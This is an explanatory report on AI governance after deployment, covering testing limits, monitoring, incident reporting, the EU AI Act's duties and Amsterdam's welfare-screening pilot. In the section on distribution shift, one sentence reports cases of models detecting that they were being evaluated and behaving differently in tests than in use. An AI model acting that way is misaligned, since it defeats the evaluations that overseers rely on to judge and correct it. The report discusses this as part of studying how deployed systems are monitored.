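# What governance requires once an AI system goes live

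## What changes when an AI system leaves development

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs to meet objectives that people set. During development, engineers design, build and test the system, and can still change or abandon it with little effect on anyone outside the project. The system is deployed when an organisation starts using it on real tasks or real people. AI governance, the rules and practices that governments and organisations use to control such systems, covers both stages, but several of its duties begin only at deployment.

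Those duties fall on two kinds of organisation. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work. An affected person is anyone for whom the system's output has consequences. If an insurer buys a tool that flags claims that look fraudulent, the software company is the provider, the insurer is the deployer, and a claimant whose payment stops while an investigator reads her file is an affected person, even if she never learns that the tool exists. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts people as affected whether or not they interact with the system. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a city builds a screening tool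 for its own welfare office. European Union law defines both roles and has further terms for the moment of release.

The split between provider and deployer also causes problems. NIST points out that the two may measure risk differently, the provider may not disclose how it measured risk, and the deployer may miss risks that its particular use brings and the provider never considered.

### From design to retirement

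The current international standard for AI system life cycles is ISO/IEC 5338, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). It covers a system from inception through design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation, continuous validation and re-evaluation to retirement. The Australian government's standard, under the heading *AI system lifecycle*, has three stages: discover, operate and retire. Practitioners usually divide the middle of the process into more stages, because that is where they decide how many people to expose to the system and how soon.

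In design, the provider of the fraud tool decides what the tool is for, which claims it will score and what counts as an error. In testing, the tool then scores old claims whose outcomes the insurer already knows. ISO/IEC 5338 allows the test data to come from a separate part of the training data's source or from a different source, and notes that a different source better tests whether a model can generalise. In shadow mode, the tool scores new claims as they arrive, but nobody acts on the scores. This avoids the risk of testing on outdated claims and harms no claimant. But it leaves out the investigators, so it cannot show whether they will trust the tool's flags too much or ignore them.

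Deployment begins with the pilot, a limited live use intended to decide whether full use should follow. A pilot counts as deployment, though people often call it a test, because it can already affect people, for example by stopping a claimant's payment. NIST lists piloting among the tasks of deployment, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dates the post-deployment period from a system's first "partial working operation". Amsterdam was therefore deploying its tool for screening welfare applications when it piloted it, and a laboratory that uses an unreleased model for work inside the company is deploying that model too.

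After a successful pilot, the deployer may choose a limited release to one region or a small share of users, so that few people are exposed while problems surface. General release removes that limit. Updates follow, such as a retrained model, a new threshold for raising a flag, or a new source of data. When the system is retired, somebody has to decide what happens to its data and who takes over its work.

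Few systems go through these stages in order. ISO/IEC 5338 prescribes no fixed sequence, and teams are expected to return to design after a failed validation, or to repeat development and deployment many times for fixes and updates. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of a Swedish consortium of companies, public agencies and research institutes govern the forward steps. Teams first state what value they expect from a system, then move from proof of concept to minimal product to rollout, with a threshold set in advance for each step. The paper treats these thresholds as provisional, on the view that only real operation can show whether the expected value is there.

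### Three changes at deployment

The first change is that possible harms become actual. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. During development, both are estimates about people who have not yet encountered the system. Once it is live, its errors affect particular people. The errors are also more numerous, because a faulty tool misjudges every file of a given type in the company, whereas an investigator with the same fault misjudges only their own files.

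Second, situations arise that nobody tested. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. ISO/IEC 5338 separates two forms that call for different checks. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a hailstorm brings the insurer ten thousand car claims of a kind rare in its old files. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, for example when fraudsters learn which claims get through and a pattern that used to mark an honest claim no longer does. Systems that generate text add a difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were under evaluation, so models may behave differently in tests than in use.

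How much damage does a shift do? Sometimes none that matters. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals. They then ran the models on later records, up to 2021, to imitate a deployment that continues while the world changes around it. They looked at three things:

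- Ranking, that is, the chance that a model scores a patient who has the condition above one who does not. It held steady. For kidney injury at one hospital the figure was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021, a difference well within chance.
- Calibration, the match between the predicted probability and how often the condition really occurs. It shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury.
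- The estimated net benefit of acting on the predictions. It did not differ significantly between years, and the pandemic brought no surge of alerts.

A measurable shift can leave a tool as useful as before. But the researchers learned this only by going back and measuring, and a hospital that tracked ranking alone would have missed the shift. The study used only past records, so it cannot show how doctors would have responded to the alerts.

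The third change is in what the people affected by the system are owed. While the fraud tool is in development, nobody owes any claimant an explanation of it. Once it affects a claimant's payment, the insurer owes her notice that it used the tool, an explanation of why she was flagged, and a correction if the decision was wrong. People also come to rely on live systems, so a provider can harm them by withdrawing a system as well as by running one that makes mistakes.

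### What a clean test record can prove

One might reply that enough testing would make most of this unnecessary. Simple arithmetic shows why it would not.

Suppose that a provider runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now ask how large p could be before a clean run becomes a real surprise, and take a 5% chance as the mark of a surprise:

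(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the provider cannot tell from 10,000 clean tests whether the system never fails or fails 300 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need about three million clean tests and, strictly speaking, would need to repeat them after every change to the system.

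Even this result rests on two generous assumptions, the first being that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really a hundred situations, each reworded a hundred times, and the system handles either every wording of a situation or none. The provider has then run closer to 100 trials, and the bound rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

The other assumption is that the tests resemble use. The rule bounds the failure rate only for the mix of cases in the tests. Suppose that one use in a hundred belongs to a type missing from the tests. At a million uses a day, that makes 10,000 uses about which the clean record, however long, gives no information. According to ISO/IEC 5338, formal testing of models has inherent limits when it comes to guarantees. Tests built around an organisation's own use help somewhat, but nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought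 of. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft four-stage method for building such tests in place of one-size-fits-all ones.

### The same tool in a different population

Tests can also mislead because of the base rate, which is the share of cases in a population that have the condition being looked for. This can happen even when every reported error rate is correct.

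The following numbers are illustrative. A fraud tool catches 60% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 30% of honest ones. The provider tested it on files that investigators had already picked out as suspicious, half of which proved fraudulent. The insurer then runs it on all incoming claims, of which 7% are fraudulent. Per 1,000 claims:

| | Half fraudulent (test files) | 7% fraudulent (live claims) |
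|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 70 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 300 | 42 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 930 |
| Honest claims flagged | 150 | 279 |
| All flags | 450 | 321 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 13% |

In both columns, the tool catches the same share of fraud and wrongly flags the same share of honest claimants. But live use involves many more honest claimants, so the share of flags that are correct falls from two in three to just over one in eight. An investigator who relies on the accuracy in the test report will treat 279 honest claimants as probable fraudsters.

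Gaps of this size are common in medicine, because rare conditions give a model too few examples to learn from. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues reduced the patients without the condition in their training data to five for every patient with it, so that one record in six was a case. In the hospitals, sepsis occurred in 1.5% and 2.1% of stays. The researchers properly evaluated their models on the natural mix. A team that used the altered mix instead could badly overestimate how often its alerts were right. The illustrative tool above would be right in 29% of its flags if one record in six were a case, but in 3% at an incidence of 1.5%. The team could not detect this difference from the ranking measure, which does not depend on the base rate.

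### Six duties

If testing cannot settle the matter in advance, somebody has to keep working on it after release. The work consists of six duties: check before first use, monitor, report incidents, control changes, answer to affected people, and withdraw. The NIST framework, which is voluntary, sorts risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. All six duties appear among the detailed items under Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 is still current, and NIST is revising it, according to the online edition of the framework's chapter *Audience* (2023).

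Before a system's first use, the framework calls for evidence of how it performs in conditions similar to those of its intended use, not just a good test score. It then calls for a decision on whether to deploy the system at all. NIST's playbook for applying the framework adds that AI may be the wrong solution to a given problem. For the insurer, a serious check would include measuring the base rate among its own claims, running the tool in shadow mode for a period, and measuring how often its investigators are right without it.

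Monitoring a live system means regularly testing whether the findings of its pre-release checks still hold. ISO/IEC 5338 sets out a routine of comparing incoming data with the training data, measuring performance on refreshed test data, deciding how often to repeat this, and, where necessary, limiting the output or falling back on a safer model. Rao and colleagues identify six kinds of monitoring, which cover function, infrastructure, human factors, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Their evidence, from three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, suggests that practice is immature. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant told them. Better software also won't reveal errors in cases that nobody investigates. For example, an insurer that investigates only the claims its tool flags will discover false alarms, but it won't find fraud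 that the tool missed unless it also audits some unflagged claims at random.

Reporting incidents carries what one deployer has seen to others who can use it. A single odd case at one insurer may be the twentieth for the provider. ISO/IEC 5338 would have organisations report and assess all incidents, including system failures and data errors, and NIST would have them inform affected communities too. Yet the term "AI incident" has no settled meaning, and Rao and colleagues found that the existing incident databases each apply their own criteria. It is also unsettled who must tell whom. In November 2026 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told US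 agencies to write in place of AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

Changes need to be controlled because an update can invalidate the evidence from earlier tests without anyone noticing. The 10,000 clean trials were run on the old version. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends automated rollback to an earlier, better version. For systems that keep learning from live data without human involvement, it recommends that predefined thresholds trigger the rollback. Some changes don't touch the software. An insurer that moves a tool from car claims to health claims changes the population, the base rate and the consequences of a mistake.

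The duty to answer to affected people covers notice, explanation and remedy. NIST asks organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to feed the results into their evaluation of the system. This last step is easy to overlook. The 279 honest claimants know that they are honest, which the insurer does not, so their appeals are some of the easiest evidence it can get that most of the flags are wrong.

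Withdrawing an AI system takes preparation. Under the framework, an organisation decides in advance who is responsible for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. ISO/IEC 5338 also covers disposal of the data, which may need to be thoroughly deleted for privacy or security but may also fall under rules that require keeping it. The organisation also needs another way to do the work. An insurer that has dismissed its experienced investigators will hesitate to switch the tool off, even if monitoring shows serious problems.

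### What delay costs

A serious objection to heavy duties at release is that they delay useful systems and leave in place the practices those systems would have improved. Suppose that staff get 10% of their decisions wrong and a new tool would get 6% wrong. In an office that makes 1,000 decisions a day, every 30 days of delay would lead to 1,200 additional wrong decisions. The people affected rarely know that a better system was waiting for approval, so they do not complain, and no incident report records the harm.

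NIST cautions that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive because it uses scarce resources on the wrong problems. OCC (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for examiners who supervise banks, lists faster and more consistent service and better defence against cyber threats among the benefits of AI. It also sets out components for testing, performance monitoring and reporting. The experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted named expense, administrative burden and the shortage of qualified staff as barriers to monitoring.

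However, the strength of this worry depends on the 6% figure. If that figure came from old files with the wrong base rate, the tool may be no better than the staff, or worse. A fair comparison also needs a measured error rate for the staff, and NIST admits that such baselines are hard to establish systematically because people and machines do the same job in different ways. The distribution of errors matters too, since a tool can make fewer mistakes overall but more that affect one group of claimants.

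The worry is still a reason to avoid a long wait before first use. The rule of three is another, since even a very long wait gives little assurance about rare failures. Monitoring, incident reporting and a tested way to withdraw the system delay first use much less, and they make it reasonable to start sooner on a small scale. This approach works for a fraud tool, where an insurer can pay a wrongly withheld claim late and with interest. The case for starting sooner is much weaker where a single failure can kill someone, or where the provider cannot take back what it has released.

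## The EU AI Act: which duties begin at release and first use

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, requires openness about some others, and places its longest list of duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, or because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The insurer's fraud tool would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but has no entry for checks on claims.

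The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Sources give different dates for the amendment because the institutions acted in turn. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

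### Two legal triggers

Most duties depend on one of two events. A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system for distribution or use in the Union in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself, for its intended purpose. Both definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that the terms come from EU product law, including the rules on medical devices.

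Placing a system on the market and putting it into service each trigger duties under the Act, and neither is quite the same as deployment. If a vendor offers a CV-screening tool for sale in March and an employer first runs it in June, the vendor's duties begin in March, three months before any candidate encounters the tool. A city that builds a welfare tool for its own staff never places it on the market, but it does put the tool into service. Without that second trigger, systems built in-house would fall outside the rules. The rules also cover a provider outside Europe if people in the Union use the system's output.

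A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A provider therefore can't call its tool a filing aid in the manual while advertising it as a way to screen out weak applicants.

### Tests on real people

Under Article 2, the Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system is released or first used. The vendor can train its tool on old applications and change it every week without having any duties under the Act, though data protection law still applies. But the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, this is because such tests can have consequences for individuals. For example, a candidate ranked last by a trial version may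 lose the job, just as she would with the finished version.

A real-world test does not count as a release if the vendor meets every condition the Act sets. If the vendor misses one, the test may legally count as putting the system into service, which brings further duties. *Article 60*, in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, lists the conditions for tests outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that an authority supervises. The vendor must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The vendor must also register the test. The test may run for at most six months, and for six more if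 the vendor notifies the authority in advance. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

Candidates must give informed consent before they take part in the test, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 61* sets out. They must know what the test is for, how long it will last, that they can refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for the tool's output to be reversed or disregarded. The vendor dates and documents the consent and gives them a copy, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

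In recruitment, an applicant who wants the job may fear that refusing consent will count against her, so it is doubtful that her consent is free. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so the vendor may again be testing on a population unlike the one its tool will be used on.

Shadow mode is a borderline case because it seems to fit the wording of the definition, even though it cannot cause anyone to lose a job. A careful vendor would ask the authority first.

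The 2026 amendment extended real-world testing, previously limited to Annex III uses, to many products with built-in AI. For some other products, which come under separate laws, the amendment lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests.

### A CV-screening tool, from sale to rejection

Suppose a chain of shops buys a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview those with the highest scores. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, as this one does. A new tool will have to go through the steps below once the high-risk duties apply, from 2 December 2027.

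Before selling the tool, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. For recruitment tools, the vendor does this itself, and no outside body checks the result. The vendor then signs a declaration, adds the CE marking also used on products such as toys and kettles, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. This gives an employer less assurance than it may suppose, because the vendor assessed its own tool, and did so before the tool was used on that employer's applicants.

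Most of the employer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Before first use, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to the system. In this example, the affected workers include any shop assistant who applies to be a manager.

The employer also has to follow the vendor's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter may formally have the authority to depart from the ranking, but she will soon stop using it if she has to justify every departure to her manager and never has to justify following the ranking.

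The employer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If the vendor built the tool for CVs in German and the employer feeds it machine translations of Polish ones, the employer has a problem that the vendor could not have found.

The employer must keep the tool's automatic logs, if it controls them, for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The logs make it possible to reconstruct what the tool did with a particular application. But a candidate whom the chain rejects in January, and who first suspects unfair treatment in September, may find that the logs no longer exist.

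The chain must tell candidates that they are subject to the system, even if the system only assists a recruiter who makes the final choice. But Article 26 does not specify how or when the chain must give this notice, and it does not require the chain to disclose the score. New York City's hiring-tool law offers some evidence of how far employers comply with such duties.

While the tool is in use, the employer must monitor it on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant information to the vendor. If the employer has reason to think, even without proof, that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. The employer then needs another way to sort several thousand applications the next morning.

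### What the vendor can see

Article 72 requires the vendor to run a post-market monitoring system, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the tool's use to tell when something needs correcting. The vendor must describe how it will do this in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the employer's own monitoring is not enough. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply to the chain in one month, and the tool puts 30 of the men and 22 of the women on the shortlist. Is it treating women worse? The pooled shortlisting rate is 26%, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

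√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.062

The observed gap of 0.08 is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the employer can conclude very little. If the vendor has 50 such customers with the same rates, it has data on 5,000 applicants of each sex. The standard error then falls to about 0.009, and the gap is about nine standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The men may still have been better qualified on average, but the vendor has found a pattern worth investigating that no customer could have detected alone.

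The same check for ethnic origin requires data that EU law usually forbids companies to process. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where using the data is strictly necessary. The extended permission does not require anyone to carry out the check.

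### Reporting a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A CV tool is unlikely to kill anyone, but if it discriminates against women it can bring about the third result.

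The vendor reports to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that the tool caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets outer limits, which run from the day the vendor or, where applicable, the employer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in the ordinary case
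- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for the disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach that harms people in several member states

A discriminatory CV tool would normally fall under the 15-day limit. If the vendor sells it across Europe, the two-day limit could apply. The vendor may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

These rules suit a crash or a power cut, which happens at a definite time. Discrimination shows up as a pattern across months of shortlists, so it is hard to say when a vendor became aware of it. It could be when an analyst first noticed the pattern or when a second analyst ruled out the innocent explanations. A vendor that doesn't want to report therefore has a motive to skip the second analysis.

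After reporting, the vendor must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restricts immediate retraining, a natural response to a fault. Keeping a copy of the faulty version makes the rule easier to follow. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. Where fundamental rights are at issue, it also informs the national bodies that protect them.

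An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the vendor, it must take over the vendor's reporting. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the employer can treat the vendor as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

### What the rejected candidate can ask for

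Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The employer has to provide this only if she asks. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

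The Act does not give a job applicant the right to have a hiring decision changed. For that she must turn to other law, above all the rules against discrimination and those on personal data. A participant in a real-world test of the same tool has more protection, because she must consent before the tool scores her and can ask the vendor to have the result disregarded. The Act gives neither right to someone applying to an employer that uses the released version. The legislators may have reasoned that a released tool, unlike a trial version, has passed its assessment, but vendors of recruitment tools carry out that assessment themselves.

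### Which deployers must assess fundamental rights

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule, which applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services when they use Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

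In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It also lists the specific risks of harm to those groups, the human oversight it has arranged, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It notifies the authority of the result and updates the assessment when something relevant changes.

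A city council that buys the same tool to hire clerks has to do all of this, but the chain of shops doesn't. The difference makes sense if the concern is state power, but much less if it is harm to the applicant, who loses a job either way. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

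The quality of the assessments will depend heavily on the form deployers fill in. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposed the main elements of a template. The official template will be a questionnaire from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act. The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to or copy parts of any impact assessment that data protection law already requires of them. This saves work, but it may also encourage deployers to copy privacy text into sections meant for other rights.

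### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the vendor's duties, sometimes without noticing. Under *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It also happens if the deployer substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

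The last case may apply to many employers. A recruiter who pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them is using the chatbot for an Annex III purpose. If the chatbot's developer did not intend that use, the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system and would then have to carry out a conformity assessment.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help its successor. The 2026 amendment lists what this help can include: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Refusing to help can now lead to a fine. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Chatbot developers have an obvious reason to include this in their terms, and an employer that overlooks it would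 have a provider's duties without the information needed to perform them.

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the vendor's assessment provides for retraining every three months within stated limits, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Lowering the chain's interview threshold from 70 points to 60 is not one either, as long as the instructions allow it. If the chain has the tool retrained on its own past hires, which the vendor never planned for, and accuracy changes, the chain has probably become a provider. If the chain uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss, it has changed the purpose.

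The definition encourages vendors to plan changes in advance, which is sensible because they can then test for them. But it also encourages vague plans, since the more kinds of change a vendor describes in its first assessment, the fewer new assessments it will need. And a company often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance until it has repeated many of the tests that a new assessment would involve.

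### Systems already in use

Article 111 exempts the provider and deployers of a high-risk system from the high-risk duties if the system was on the market or in service before those duties start to apply, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council clarified that the date of the first unit determines whether every later unit of the same type and model is exempt. So a vendor that lawfully releases its CV tool in November 2027 can still sell the same design to new customers in 2030, and people who apply to those customers will have no right under Article 26 to be told about the tool.

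Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

The exemption makes sense because a company could not have designed a product in 2022 to meet requirements that did not exist. But it gives vendors a motive to release before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged, even where a redesign would make the tool fairer. Competition may limit the damage, since customers tend to want new features, and a vendor that adds them will probably soon lose the exemption.

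### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes without consent, and marking of AI-generated content by generators on the market before August 2026 |
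| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including CV screening |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under the transparency duties in Article 50, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the chain uses a chatbot for first interviews, candidates must already be able to tell that it is a machine, but the Act does not yet require the chain to tell them anything when it uses a tool that only ranks CVs.

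The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification, the technical requirements and the duties in Articles 16 to 27. It did not postpone Articles 72, 73 and 86, which cover monitoring, incident reports and explanations, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply. On the most natural reading, the vendor of a CV tool has nothing to report until December 2027.

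### Missing standards and unfinished guidance

The amendment postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the duties for products by 12. According to its recitals, the reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and governments had not set up national authorities in time.

Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no accuracy figure for CV tools or any other system. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, fill in such details, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Without a standard, each provider must decide what is appropriate without knowing whether an authority will agree.

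The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, though under the recitals, the Commission should have supporting measures in place in time. Some of those measures have their own deadlines. For example, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first vendors need a plan. The guidance will include a voluntary template instead of the binding one the Commission was originally to impose.

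The amendment now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which covers deployers, but sets no deadline. Guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out for consultation that September. It describes incident reports as an early warning system for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable.

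### Too heavy, or only late?

Companies that find the Act too heavy can cite the amendment's recitals, where the legislators call the compliance burden "heavier than expected". A vendor with ten employees needs a risk management process, a technical file, a quality management system and a monitoring plan before its first sale. A large competitor needs the same things but can spread the cost over many more customers. If small vendors give up, employers will have fewer tools to choose from, and some will continue to have tired people skim CVs, which doesn't guarantee fairness either.

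Seen this way, the delay solved little. Small firms got simpler documentation and a simpler quality system, and the duty to train staff in AI became a weaker duty to support their learning. Otherwise, the main duties for a CV tool are the ones that were due to apply in August 2026. If they were too heavy then, they still will be in December 2027, unless new standards make them cheaper to meet. Firms that had already spent money to meet the original deadline gained least from the delay.

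The case for the duties is that people need information to challenge a decision made with AI. A rejected job applicant doesn't know that a tool scored her, what it scored her on, or how it scored the others. Discrimination law already protects her, but she would need evidence to use it. The European Commission makes this argument with hiring as one of its examples, saying that it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a given result. Notice, logs and explanations give her a starting point for finding that evidence. They matter more when many companies use the same tool. If 50 companies use a faulty one, she can be rejected by all of them because of the same fault.

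Much of the dispute comes from treating the duties as a single package. The expensive duties, which also depend on standards, fall mainly on the vendor before release. Telling candidates about the tool and keeping the logs cost an employer little, and an employer can inform candidates with one sentence in a job advertisement, without a European standard. The legislators could have let these two duties start in August 2026 and postponed the rest. It was fair to delay oversight and monitoring, because an employer can't do either properly until the vendor has supplied the instructions that the Act requires, and the duties can't be enforced until the enforcement authorities exist. But these are weak reasons for leaving applicants uninformed for another 16 months.

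## Amsterdam's welfare-screening pilot

In 2023, before any of the AI Act's rules applied, Amsterdam tested a welfare-screening tool called Slimme Check, or Smart Check, on live applications for a few months. The city had begun designing the tool in 2019 and built it for its own staff, so the city was both provider and deployer. It stopped the project in November 2023.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the pilot because the city handed over its code and documents at once when investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked for them. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports published the analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

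### Why the city was careful

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents receiving childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and in 2021 the government resigned. Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid a similar scandal, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature based on interviews with the tool's builders and critics. The city had itself used an older tool, since abandoned, that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

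The existing process also had faults. A caseworker reads each application and sends any that look wrong to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home. Her payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators, and pick out a larger share of applications with real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

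### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores people can take apart. During training, the model learns a separate curve for each feature of an application. The curve shows how much each possible value raises or lowers suspicion. To score an application, the model adds up the 15 results. In its basic form, the calculation is

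score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)))

where x₁ to x₁₅ are the applicant's values, f₁ to f₁₅ are the curves and b is a fixed starting value. The formula turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. The city set the threshold for a flag at 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24.

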